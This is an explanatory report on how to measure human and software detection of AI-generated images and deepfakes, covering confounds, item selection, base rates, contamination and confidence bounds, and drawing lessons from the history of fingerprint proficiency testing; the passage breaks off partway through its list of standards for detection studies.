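Software is especially prone to relying on incidental differences between real and generated items. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports that in some widely used datasets all the real images are JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space, while the generated images are in lossless formats. A detector trained on such a dataset can learn to recognise JPEG compression and score almost perfectly on a test with the same flaw. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on the GenImage dataset had learned from compression and image size. Removing those differences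 substantially changed how well the detectors worked on images from other generators.

Converting everything to JPEG at the end is only a partial remedy, because the real images will then have been compressed twice and the synthetic ones once, which can leave a trace. It is safer to start with uncompressed files for both and apply the same cropping, resizing and compression. A simple check is to train a classifier on only file size, dimensions and compression settings. If it beats chance, these properties still reveal which images are synthetic.

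People also rely on irrelevant differences between real and synthetic items. The real images in Microsoft's quiz were copyright-free pictures that nobody had matched to the synthetic ones. Only three of the roughly 1,000 images had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real photographs from the US national archives with unusual light and colour. The hardest showed American troops in Afghanistan, and 87% of the players who saw it judged it synthetic. Roca and colleagues suspect that the public has come to associate AI with an over-refined studio look. If so, the quiz partly measured how well players could tell polished pictures from plain ones.

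To match the subject matter, Pavão used the caption and dimensions of each real picture as the prompt for its synthetic counterpart. He acknowledges that, as a result, someone who sees two similar pictures may guess that one is real and the other is not. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, paired 300 real video clips with 300 deepfakes made from them, and avoided this problem by never showing a participant both clips in a pair.

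### How selection sets the difficulty

Generators produce both convincing and unconvincing images, so the score depends largely on which images the researchers choose for the test. The table compares three image studies, with d′ and c calculated from each study's overall rates.

| Study | How the researchers chose synthetic images | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
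| Pavão | The most realistic of several attempts per prompt | 52% | 44% | 0.19 | +0.05 |
| Roca and colleagues | A mixture of easy and hard images | 63% | about 40% | about 0.6 | about 0 |
| Kamali and colleagues | The 450 most convincing of more than 3,000 | 76% | 26% | 1.35 | −0.03 |

Pavão set out to build a hard test. All 120 of his pictures show men or women. The 165 participants completed 233 sessions of 20 pictures each and were right 54% of the time. This result supports the claim that people can barely recognise the best output of Midjourney v7, but not the much broader claim in the paper's title.

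Roca and colleagues wanted their test images to realistically reflect what people were likely to meet. About 12,500 players made roughly 287,000 judgements and got 62% right. Two thirds of those judgements were of synthetic images, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have been right about 67% of the time and beaten the average. This makes a coin flip, which the paper says players slightly outperformed, the wrong comparison. The paper does not state the false-alarm rate (how often players called real images synthetic), but its counts put it at about 40%. Players called synthetic images synthetic more often than that, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

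We can't attribute the difference between 54% and 62% to selection alone, because the studies also used different generators, subjects and participants. The images in the third row of the table were also hand-picked, yet people did far better on them, which shows how much those other factors matter.

A follow-up by Kamali and colleagues isolates the effect of selection more cleanly. They reran the prompts for 39 of their hand-picked images at least 11 times each and kept every result. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise as synthetic than 84% of the 482 new ones. For originals that only 30% to 50% of viewers had recognised, accuracy on the new versions was 31 percentage points higher. For originals that more than 80% had recognised, the difference was 4 points. The 31-point difference probably overstates the effect of people selecting images for realism, because the researchers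 grouped the originals by how hard they had turned out to be. When an image is exceptionally hard for its prompt, other images from that prompt will usually be easier, even if nobody selected it.

The right way to select items depends on the claim a study wants to make. Hand-picked items test how well people detect the work of a careful deceiver, and Pavão argues that anyone posting a fake portrait would also choose the best attempt. A random sample of a generator's outputs tests how well people detect its typical work. Neither method measures how well people detect the synthetic media that circulates online. That would require sampling items from online sources and finding another way to establish which are synthetic.

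Researchers can also select items after collecting the data. To focus on ambiguous images, Kamali and colleagues left out every image that more than 90% of viewers had judged correctly. This removed 68 synthetic images but only 4 real ones. If viewers had caught 95% of the excluded fakes, the average hit rate on the full set would have been about 79% rather than 76%. To judge how well people do in general, a reader needs the figure for the full set. Forensic tests have often had the opposite fault, with items so easy that nearly everyone passes.

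Accuracy also depends on what the image shows. Players of Microsoft's quiz did best on pictures of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, where every image showed people, viewers did worst on simple portraits, recognising 73% of the synthetic ones, compared with 77% of the synthetic full-body shots. Among images that fewer than 80% of viewers had judged correctly, the kind of flaw made little difference to the average hit rate, which was 65% for images with anatomical errors, 65% for those with a waxy or cinematic style, and 64% for those with objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings. But about a third of the images with faulty objects had hit rates between 40% and 60%, compared with just over a fifth for each of the other two kinds.

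### Viewing conditions

Kamali and colleagues randomly varied viewing time after a participant had judged five images. With one second, participants correctly judged about 72% of both real and synthetic images. With five seconds, both figures rose to 77%. At 20 seconds, only the hit rate had improved further, to 82%. Across these three viewing times, d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.5 and then to about 1.65, with almost no change in bias.

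Randomisation lets us attribute this result to time. Pavão also found that slower answers were more accurate, but his participants chose their own pace, and careful people may differ from hasty ones in other ways.

Josephs and colleagues tested several features of ordinary browsing. They recruited 180 people for each of five versions of an experiment with silent 12-second clips of faces. In the baseline version, half of 100 clips were deepfakes and participants had as long as they liked. Each of the other versions changed one thing: only 20% of the clips were deepfakes, or the clip disappeared after two seconds, or participants had to count odd digits that appeared on the video while they watched, or heavy compression blurred the picture. The last of these gave the following results alongside the rest:

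| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| 20% deepfakes | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | +0.48 |
| Two seconds | 65% | 28% | 1.04 | +0.11 |
| Counting digits | 67% | 31% | 1.03 | +0.03 |
| Blurred video | 66% | 40% | about 0.67 | −0.08 |

The paper reports a d′ of 4.57 for blurred video, which must be a misprint, because the hit and false-alarm rates give about 0.67. The other d′ values are averages over individuals and are slightly higher than those calculated from the rates in the table.

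The hit rate fell in all four altered conditions, but for different reasons. Blurring, distraction and a two-second limit on clip length reduced sensitivity, blurring by far the most. Making deepfakes rare caused only a small, statistically non-significant drop in sensitivity, but it moved the criterion strongly toward "authentic". The two-second limit also shifted the criterion, though much less.

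Accuracy would have hidden the effect of rarity. At baseline, the participants missed 27% of the deepfakes, and the rates in the table give an accuracy of about 73%. With 20% deepfakes, they missed 45%, but their accuracy rose to about 78% (0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 84%).

These experiments still overestimate people's ability to detect deepfakes in some respects. All the participants knew that they were looking for deepfakes. In *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva list three more features that probably raised detection: the clips were close-ups of faces, they came from a single source, and participants were told after each answer whether they were right.

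Feedback of this kind trains people on the test set. It can also remove a bias that would matter outside the laboratory. Participants in the study by Kamali and colleagues also received feedback. They began by calling 63% of images fake, but this tendency weakened after only a few images. Feedback should therefore be withheld in a study of untrained viewers, though a study of learning needs it. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) points out that most existing work covers only first judgements, before any correction or repetition.

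### When fakes are rare

Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, have long known that people miss more targets when targets are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect despite their experience, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

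In signal detection terms, the usual explanation is a shift in the criterion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Only inserting bursts of trials with many targets and feedback helped, and it raised false alarms along with hits, as a criterion shift would.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked 60 people's attention during searches with 10% or 50% targets and attribute most of the misses to drifting thoughts instead. If participants in the deepfake experiments by Josephs and colleagues had stopped paying attention on a quarter of the clips and answered "authentic" by default, hits would have fallen from the baseline of 73% to 55%, which matches the measured figure. But false alarms would have fallen only to 21%, and the measured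 figure was 16%. Inattention may have contributed, but greater caution fits these numbers better than inattention alone.

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) varied the base rate in a series of experiments with 2,215 people and found no statistically significant effect. This may be consistent with the result for face clips, because if the rarity of fakes shifts the criterion but not sensitivity, a measure of how well people tell real speeches from fabricated ones should change little. The effect also depends on participants learning from instructions, feedback or experience that fakes are rare.

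A test with 50% synthetic items can estimate sensitivity reasonably well but will probably overstate the hit rate in places where fakes are rare. Even the 20% that Josephs, Fosco and Oliva used is hundreds of times the share of AI-generated faces that researchers found among Twitter profile pictures.

### How many people, and which ones

Most of these samples consist of volunteers. Pavão recruited through personal networks and social media, and suspects that his participants knew more about AI than most people. Kamali and colleagues drew 50,444 visitors from 165 countries to a public website, but collected no information about age or background. A volunteer sample this large can still be unrepresentative. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, participants in their 60s averaged 65.9%, far below the study's figures of about 85%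 for real and synthetic portraits. An estimate based mostly on students would therefore be much too high for the general public.

The number of items matters as much as the number of people. Suppose accuracy varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A test with 20 images then has a standard error of 3.4 points from the choice of images alone, even if a million people take it. With 200 images, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. In Pavão's test, accuracy varied widely between images, from 26% to 87%.

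A test can draw on a large pool of items and still be short if each participant judges a random part of the pool. Josephs and colleagues showed each person 100 of their 600 clips. To decide how many people to recruit, they ran a pilot and resampled its data to see when the average score for a clip stopped fluctuating. The average settled at about six viewers per clip, so they doubled that and rounded up to 15.

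### No errors in *n* trials

The number of items also limits what a clean record can prove. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

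*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test produces no errors on *n* items, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, viewers' averaged ratings produced no false alarms on 40 authentic clips, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7.5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 authentic items and no errors. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, which is 1.6% for 300 items.

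The formula requires independent judgements. If 1,000 people each judge the same ten real photographs and nobody calls any of them synthetic, putting 10,000 into the formula gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the false-alarm rate, but only for those ten photographs. People tend to agree about the same photograph, so *n* is closer to ten when estimating how many photographs in general would raise false alarms. The formula is only a rough approximation when *n* is this small, but the exact calculation still gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of photographs that people would wrongly flag.

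The same applies to detectors. Three hundred frames from one video, or 300 essays by one author, are not 300 independent trials. Researchers should count the sources instead. The model with terms for people and items accounts for the remaining dependence, if there are some errors to analyse.

### Items the judge has seen before

A test item is contaminated if the judge encountered it, or something nearly identical, before the test. The score then reflects memory as well as detection. Kamali and colleagues let human participants tick a box marked "I have seen this before" and discarded those answers, about 2% of the total. Real photographs accounted for 62% of the discarded answers, and the most frequent was a portrait of Martin Luther King Jr.

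Pavão's real pictures come from a public dataset that developers use to train image models, so a general AI model might label them "real" because it was trained on them. Its false-alarm rate would then look lower than it would on new photographs. The test is still suitable for people, who are unlikely to have browsed the dataset. Pavão has also published the labelled images, as many researchers do so that others can check their work, and any later detector may have been trained on them.

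The best protection against contamination is material newer than the model's training data. This conflicts with using old photographs to guarantee authenticity, and the usual solution is to take new ones. Researchers can also keep part of the test set private and compare scores on the public and private parts. If the items are equally difficult, a clearly higher score on the public part suggests contamination. Sending an item to a commercial model gives its maker a copy, so a private set stays private only if the terms of service rule out training on it. Test items also shouldn't be near-duplicates of training data, such as other frames from the same video.

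### A specimen design for face images

Suppose researchers want to know how well adults recognise synthetic portraits, and how much their accuracy depends on selection and base rate. They photograph 300 volunteers of varied ages and backgrounds, save the uncompressed files and put none of them online. They then describe each portrait's pose, clothing, background and lighting, and use the description to prompt one of three current generators, assigning 100 portraits to each. They run each prompt twelve times. The first output goes into an uncurated set, and an assistant picks the most convincing of the twelve for a curated set. The researchers put all the images through the same cropping, resizing and single round of compression.

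The researchers recruit 600 adults with quotas for age and assign them at random to three equal groups. Each person judges 60 portraits.

| Group | Synthetic portraits | Share synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| A | Uncurated | 50% |
| B | Curated | 50% |
| C | Uncurated | 10% |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of selection, and comparing A with C shows the effect of the base rate. Participants learn the true share of synthetic portraits beforehand, because without feedback they could not reliably work it out. They see each portrait for five seconds and answer on a six-step scale from "surely authentic" to "surely synthetic". No participant sees both a portrait and its synthetic counterpart. In group A, each image receives about 20 judgements.

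Before the main study, the researchers run 20 people through the whole procedure and inspect the saved data. This is worth a day's work because it can catch faults like the one in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, where an error in the online form spoiled the checklist answers of 202 participants, 12% of the total. The researchers also register in advance which answers they will exclude and how they will calculate the results. They report hit rates, false-alarm rates, d′ and c for each group and generator, using a model that allows for differences between people and between portraits.

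The detectors classify the same files, using thresholds set on other photographs. If a detector flags none of the 300 authentic portraits, the researchers can report a false-alarm rate below 1% for portraits taken this way, but not for holiday snapshots or passport scans. The researchers publish half the images with the results and keep the rest for testing later models.

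## What forensic proficiency testing revealed about overstated accuracy

Fingerprint examiners made confident claims about their accuracy decades before anyone sold a deepfake detector. They compare a latent print, the often smudged mark a finger leaves at a crime scene, with an exemplar, a clear print from a known person, to decide whether the same finger made both. *More Than Zero* (Cole, 2005) quotes a federal appeals court, which summarized testimony by Stephen Meagher, a senior FBI examiner, as putting the error rate at "essentially zero". Meagher conceded that individual examiners differ and sometimes err, but said a second examiner's check kept the risk small.

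Support for such claims came largely from proficiency tests, in which examiners judge samples whose true source the organisers know. In a declared test, the examiners know they are being tested. In a blind test, the organisers hide the samples among real cases. The signal here is "same source", so a false alarm, which examiners call a false positive, means declaring a match between prints from different people. A false negative, or wrong exclusion, means ruling out the person who left the print. Examiners can also answer "inconclusive".

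### Crime laboratories in the 1970s

The first nationwide programme to test American crime laboratories ran for three years in the 1970s. Peterson, Fabricant and Field (1978), in *Crime Laboratory Proficiency Testing Research Program*, describe how it mailed 21 sets of manufactured evidence, such as paint, bloodstains and fired bullets, to more than 200 laboratories. Participation was voluntary and anonymous. The results varied enormously from one kind of evidence to another, as this selection shows:

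| Evidence | Laboratories responding | Share giving an "unacceptable" response |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs (second test) | 181 | 1.7% |
| Fibres | 120 | 1.7% |
| Blood (first test) | 158 | 3.8% |
| Firearms (first test) | 124 | 28.2% |
| Soil | 93 | 35.5% |
| Paint (second test) | 111 | 51.4% |
| Blood (second test) | 132 | 71.2% |

Only a quarter of the laboratories gave acceptable responses to everything they attempted, and some of those had attempted a single test.

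These percentages include more than wrong answers. Peterson and colleagues also counted a response as unacceptable if the laboratory's data did not support its correct conclusion, or if it answered "inconclusive" without explaining why. In the second blood test, laboratories had to say whether two stains could have had the same origin. Jonakait (1991), in *Forensic Science*, reports that 50 laboratories wrongly said they could have, 26 were inconclusive, and 52 correctly told the stains apart, although 14 of those 52 had made mistakes in typing the blood. So just over half of the 71% of responses judged unacceptable were wrong in a way that could help convict an innocent person. Most of the rest were inconclusive or reached the right answer with faulty work.

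A later firearms test used three bullets from two guns. About 9% of the laboratories gave clearly wrong answers, either attributing all three bullets to one gun or saying that no two came from the same gun. Another 5% or so reported inconclusive results.

Jonakait argues that errors must have been more common in real casework than in these tests, because only volunteers took part, they could know that they were handling test samples, and the samples were simpler than real evidence. He cites a 1977 study in which drug-testing laboratories were more accurate on specimens declared as tests than on duplicates disguised as patients' specimens. Peterson and colleagues agree that much of the test evidence was in its simplest form (the hair test, for example, contained no human hair). But some laboratories gave the samples to trainees, which could have made their scores worse than their casework.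 The tests therefore can't establish how often laboratories erred in real cases, though they make it hard to believe that the rate was close to zero for every kind of evidence.

Examiners could sincerely believe that their error rate was close to zero because they rarely found out when they were wrong. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Optimizing Human Performance in Crime Laboratories through Testing and Feedback* (2016) compares them with pilots, who soon learn of a navigation error because the plane fails to arrive. An examiner who matches a print to the wrong person seldom learns of the mistake. Even a conviction doesn't confirm the match, because the match may be what persuaded the jury. Similarly, few people who try to spot synthetic media ever learn whether a picture they scrolled past was real.

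### The 1995 test and the FBI's scores

In 1995, a commercial firm, Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), issued a fingerprint test approved by the examiners' professional body, the International Association for Identification (Menzel, 1997, *On the Identification of Fingerprints*). Fewer than half of the participants got everything right.

The FBI used CTS tests only for the few supervisors who wrote its internal tests. One of them made a false positive in 1995, on a test with seven latent prints and exemplars from four people. According to Pollak's (2002) opinion in *United States v. Llera Plaza*, Meagher investigated and concluded that the supervisor had judged the prints correctly but recorded the answer wrongly.

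Classifying errors as clerical can greatly lower a reported error rate. *Report of Latent Print Examiner Accuracy During Comparison Training Exercises* (Wertheim, Langenburg and Moenssens, 2006) covers 92 participants with more than a year's experience, who declared 5,861 matches during training exercises. Sixty-one of those matches (1.04%) were wrong. The researchers classified 59 of the errors as clerical, leaving two (0.034%). The smaller figure may be a fair estimate of how often experienced people misread a print under those conditions. But a clerical error in a real case can still implicate the wrong person unless someone catches it, so judging how far to trust a reported match requires the larger figure too.

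Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* ruling, federal judges have considered a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. In January 2002, Judge Louis Pollak applied that ruling to the fingerprint evidence in a drug and murder case. He found that examiners generally accepted fingerprint comparison, but that nobody had tested it adequately and the evidence on its error rate was unpersuasive either way. He ruled that examiners could show the jury similarities between two prints but could not testify that the prints came from the same person.

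The government asked Pollak to reconsider and offered the FBI's proficiency scores as new evidence. From 1995 to 2001, examiners had taken 447 tests and made four errors. Three were missed matches on the FBI's internal tests, and the fourth was the supervisor's false positive on the CTS test. Pollak gives the error rate as just under 1%. That is the rate per test, and each test contained several latent prints, so the rate per comparison was lower.

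The main weakness of this evidence was the tests' lack of independence, not their number. If the 431 internal tests had been independent, the absence of false positives would put the true false positive rate below about 0.7% per test. But the same people took a test every year, and most of those tested in a given year took tests with the same structure, written by their own supervisors. Meagher, the government's main witness on the results, had helped write the internal test every year.

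The defence argued that the tests were too easy. Its witness Allan Bayle, a former Scotland Yard examiner, objected that the prints were too clear. Loviglio reported for the Associated Press, in *FBI Tests to Certify Fingerprint Experts are a 'Joke'*, that Bayle called the tests "a joke". In March, Pollak accepted that the tests were less demanding than they should have been, but he reversed his ruling and allowed the examiners to give their opinions. The legal newsletter Punch and Jurists, in *U.S. v. Llera-Plaza* (2002), called the reversal a "dramatic judicial retreat".

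### The Mayfield error

Two years later, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who spent two weeks in custody as a material witness. According to Cole, two more FBI examiners and an expert working for Mayfield's defence had confirmed the match. The Spanish police had doubted it from the start and resisted the FBI's pressure to accept it. Cole argues that if the bomb had gone off in the United States, no other agency would have examined the print and the error might never have been discovered.

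Cole collected 22 publicly known cases in which fingerprint examiners had named the wrong person. The error emerged through the normal criminal trial process in only 27% of them. Most of the others were exposed by remarkable luck, such as when the real culprit confessed or a person identified as dead turned up alive. Cole also recounts the case of Stephan Cowans, who served six and a half years for shooting a police officer before DNA testing cleared him.

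More than half of the known errors occurred in homicide cases, although homicides make up only about 1% of felony charges. Homicides get more scrutiny, so more of the errors in them probably come to light. Cole estimates that if fingerprint errors had been exposed at the same rate in all felonies, there might have been about 600 known cases instead of 22. That estimate assumes that errors are equally common in all kinds of cases, but pressure may make them more common in homicide cases. In its review of the Mayfield case, the FBI blamed the pressure of a high-profile investigation for influencing the first examiner and tainting the verification.

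A list of exposed errors can't produce an error rate because it doesn't include the total number of comparisons examiners made. But it does offer evidence about the safeguards they relied on. At least two examiners had endorsed the false match in 12 of the 22 cases. The second examiner usually knew the first's conclusion, which Cole suggests makes a verifier more likely to confirm an error than to catch it.

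### How easy were the tests?

Bayle's complaint was one expert's opinion. Researchers have since checked the difficulty of commercial tests in several ways, and their results mostly support him.

On the latest CTS fingerprint test as of early 2019, 91% of respondents earned a perfect score. *Three Attorneys Participate in Fingerprint Proficiency Testing* (Max, Cavise and Gutierrez, 2019) reports that three lawyers from the Cook County Public Defender's office in Chicago, none trained in fingerprint comparison, took the 2018 tests. Their combined answers matched the consensus in 33 of 36 comparisons, with no false positives. An examiner who tells a jury that they made no false positives on a test has therefore done no better on that measure than three untrained lawyers.

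The lawyers still missed one comparison in twelve, whereas most professionals missed none. Gardner, Kelley and Pan (2019), in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, also found that a CTS test distinguished experienced from inexperienced respondents. But the tests contain few difficult prints, so they can't show how often a competent examiner fails on one.

Gardner and colleagues surveyed 198 examiners who had just taken a CTS test and ran the test prints through software that scores image quality. The prints scored highly, and the examiners found the test relatively easy and also representative of casework, which suggests that much of their ordinary work may be easy too. But when Kelley, Gardner and colleagues surveyed 322 examiners for *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing?* (2020), they found that the items examiners thought most like real casework were also the hardest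 and had the poorest prints. An overall score on such a test therefore mostly reflects items that are weak evidence of how examiners perform in the cases where mistakes are most likely.

Laboratories have an incentive to buy easy proficiency tests because they look bad if their staff fail. The president of CTS told the National Commission on Forensic Science in 2015 that he had been under commercial pressure to make the tests easier. That doesn't prove that the company gave in, but it does show that customers wanted easier tests, which would make high scores less informative.

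*Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches* (Koehler and Liu, 2020) reports high false-positive rates on difficult comparisons. In a mandatory test, 125 fingerprint agencies received two pairs of prints that came from different people but had many features in common. The false-positive rates were 15.9% (17 of 107) and 28.1% (27 of 96). These rates exclude some of the agencies, and counting all 125 would lower them to 13.6% and 21.6%, still far above any rate in the FBI's internal tests.

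Two deliberately difficult pairs can't establish the average error rate in casework either, because most prints from different people look nothing alike. But close non-matches are becoming more common as police search ever larger databases. A search returns the most similar prints among millions, so an innocent person on the list is likely to have a print much like the one from the crime scene.

### What examiners say in reply

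Many examiners and test-makers would accept much of this but say that critics are using the tests for the wrong purpose. A proficiency test checks that staff are competent and that the laboratory's procedures work. CTS has warned against using its results to estimate a discipline's error rate. The Commission compares the tests to a driving test, which screens out people who can't drive but doesn't show how well the others would drive on an icy mountain road. In 1978, Peterson and colleagues likewise stressed that an "unacceptable" response was not necessarily an error or a measure of a laboratory's competence.

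This is a good defence of the tests, but it also means that neither a poor score nor a perfect one shows whether fingerprint evidence is reliable. Examiners have often used their results as if they did. According to Max and colleagues, some in the field have cited very high pass rates as evidence that the field's overall error rate is low, and examiners routinely mention their own results when courts assess their qualifications. The government did the same in *Llera Plaza*.

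Examiners' stronger reply to the charge that nobody knows their error rate is that researchers have measured it since 2011 in studies designed for that purpose. The best-known of these found very few false positives.

### The FBI's black-box study

After the Mayfield error, an FBI review committee recommended research into how well examiners perform. This led to a black-box study, which scores examiners' conclusions against the correct answers without examining how they reached them. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, recruited 169 examiners with a median of ten years' experience. Each received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 of the pool's pairs and from different fingers in the other 224. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, the researchers searched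 a database of more than 58 million people for similar prints.

For each pair, the examiner first saw the latent print alone and decided whether it was good enough to use. If so, the exemplar appeared, and the examiner answered "same source", "different source" or "inconclusive". Examiners could not go back to an earlier pair.

When examiners considered a latent print good enough to identify someone, they made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. The false-negative rate was 7.5%. Five examiners made the six false positives, while 85% of examiners made at least one false negative. About two thirds of the participants had said they were unaware of ever having made such an error since their training. Even professionals can be unaware of a common error if nobody tells them about it.

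No two examiners made the same false positive. On one of the pairs, one examiner out of 30 declared a match and 24 correctly excluded it. So an independent second opinion would probably have caught all six false positives. Cole found that verification often failed, but his verifiers generally knew the first examiner's answer, so their opinions weren't independent. Gardner and colleagues also found verification largely ineffective at reducing errors on the CTS test.

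A second opinion helps less with false negatives. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same matching pair 0.85% of the time, compared with about 0.3% if such errors were spread evenly across pairs. The rate is higher because some pairs mislead many examiners. For one distorted print, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded the right finger. Similarly, a second viewer, or a second detector trained on the same data, may repeat the first one's mistake on a convincing deepfake.

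The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Most participants were volunteers, and all knew they were being tested. They judged images on a screen and could not consult colleagues, which they might do in casework. The FBI's laboratory helped design and analyse the study, which was therefore not fully independent of the profession it assessed. Ulery and colleagues thought it impracticable to obtain a representative sample of examiners or casework, since no list of all American examiners exists.

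The 0.1% figure also does not show how often examiners gave no answer. In 23% of all decisions, they judged the latent print unusable and made no comparison. Some examiners reached a conclusion on only 7% of the pairs from different fingers, while others did so on 96%. How to score an "inconclusive" is disputed, and readers can't judge the question for themselves unless the study reports how many there were.

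### Upper bounds

Six errors in 4,083 comparisons is an observed rate of about 0.1%, but the true rate could be higher. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the evidence for fingerprint, firearm and other forensic comparisons. It concluded that only black-box studies could establish the validity of methods that depend on an examiner's judgement. It also wanted false-positive rates reported with an upper 95% confidence bound, so that juries would hear how high the true rate might plausibly be.

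The calculation extends the rule of three. With six errors in *n* trials, the upper bound on the error rate is about 11.8/*n*, because a rate that high would produce six or fewer errors only 5% of the time. For 4,083 comparisons, the bound is 0.29%, or about one in 345.

The study's other figures imply that examiners gave a definite answer in only about 3,600 of the 4,083 comparisons. Excluding the inconclusive answers raises the estimate from 0.15% to 0.17%, and the upper bound to 0.33%, or about one in 300. This makes little practical difference here, but it would matter much more in a study where half the answers were inconclusive.

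Even this bound is too optimistic, because the 4,083 comparisons involved only 224 pairs of prints and were not independent. Four of the five latent prints that led to a false positive came from galvanised metal, on which the developed ridges often appeared light instead of dark. A laboratory that handles many such prints could have a false-positive rate well above the study's average.

PCAST also asked for large, representative samples of examiners and evidence, organisers with no stake in the outcome, and repetition by separate research groups. It distinguished between whether a method can work and whether a particular examiner applies it reliably. A black-box study addresses the first question, but the second requires regular tests of individuals on realistic samples.

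In *Proficiency Tests to Estimate Error Rates in the Forensic Sciences*, Koehler (2011) doubts that laboratories can usefully measure individual error rates. An examiner who makes 100 comparisons without a mistake could still have a true error rate of 3%, and would understandably resent hearing that figure in court. Koehler proposes estimating one general rate for the field instead. Organisers would pick real cases at random, make similar evidence, and give it to a random sample of all examiners who testify, who could not opt out. A court could then adjust the general rate for what it knows about a particular examiner and print.

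### Blind tests in Houston

Koehler also wanted the tests to be blind. Examiners who know they are being tested may take more care, and they may also change how much evidence they require before declaring a match. In signal detection terms, knowing about the test can change both their sensitivity and their criterion.

Many people in forensic science thought that blind testing was impractical, because examiners often talk directly to detectives and read police reports. A fake case would then need fake paperwork and a detective willing to lie. The Houston Forensic Science Center avoids most of these problems by placing case managers between the police and the examiners. An examiner normally sees only the evidence and the information relevant to the task, so a manager can add a test case that looks like any other. By 2016 the centre was testing this way in three disciplines, and it later expanded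 to six, without a substantial increase in its budget. Smaller laboratories with no separate quality division would find this approach harder to copy.

*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 latent prints from 144 blind fingerprint cases over about two and a half years. The prints averaged 53.4 on a quality scale from 0 to 100, with roughly equal numbers of good, bad and very poor ones. Examiners made no false positives but did make other errors.

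This is encouraging, because the examiners had no reason to be unusually careful and some of the prints were unclear. But the sample is small. If each of the 376 prints had been an independent chance for a false positive, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be 0.8%. The real bound must be higher, because some prints were never compared with anyone else's and prints from the same case are not independent. Counting cases instead of prints gives an upper bound of 2.1%.

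The blind programme also revealed failures in the database search, which neither a declared proficiency test nor a black-box study would normally detect. When the right person's prints were in the police database, the computer search listed that person only 41.7% of the time, so even a perfect examiner would have missed most of the available matches. Ulery and colleagues gave their participants ready-made pairs, so their false-negative rate doesn't include search failures. Similarly, a deepfake detector may do well on prepared clips but contribute little in a newsroom where suspicious clips never reach it.

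### Separating skill from caution

In 2001, a year before *Llera Plaza*, Phillips, Saks and Peterson proposed that forensic science adopt signal detection theory, which they argued could separate examiners' diagnostic skill from the thresholds they use. They illustrated the theory with existing proficiency data. Psychologists and radiologists already relied on it, but forensic scientists had barely used it.

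The black-box study's results imply that examiners declared a match in about 61% of the comparisons where the prints really matched, and in 0.15% of those where they didn't. If we treat an inconclusive answer as a failure to declare a match, these rates give a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of about +1.3. Examiners are very good at telling matching prints from non-matching ones, and they demand strong evidence before declaring a match.

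Both facts contribute to the low false-positive rate. If the evidence for matches and non-matches follows bell curves of equal width, the same examiners with a neutral cut-off would wrongly declare a match for about 5% of non-matching pairs, and miss about 5% of matches instead of 39%. So the 0.1% false-positive rate depends on examiners remaining cautious. If an urgent terrorism case makes them less cautious, that rate could rise sharply even if their skill stays the same. This may have contributed to the error in the Mayfield case, although the similarity of the two prints and a verification that wasn't independent are also plausible causes.

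### Standards for a detection study

The forensic record supports seven standards, which apply equally to people, deepfake detectors and AI-text detectors.

1. Report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, with the counts behind each. If the researchers set aside some errors as clerical or technical, they should also give the rates with those errors included.

2. Match the difficulty of the test to the claim, and measure it. For images and video this means reporting such things as resolution, compression and how the items were selected, and for text, its length and any editing. Results for easy and hard items should also appear separately, because an average can hide failures on the hard ones.

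3. Make the test blind where possible, and have someone with no stake in the result run it. A newsroom could plant known fakes among ordinary submissions, if it has a reliable way to stop them from being published. Software can't try harder because it knows about a test, but its developer can tune it to a familiar benchmark, so an independent tester should use the version that customers get and items that the developer has never seen.

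4. Choose participants who represent the people that the claim is about, and say how many refused or dropped out. Volunteers from a forensic association can't stand in for every examiner, nor a company's best-performing detector for the whole market.

5. Give an upper confidence bound on each error rate, especially when the observed rate is zero. The calculation should allow for repeated judgements of the same items and for several items from the same source.

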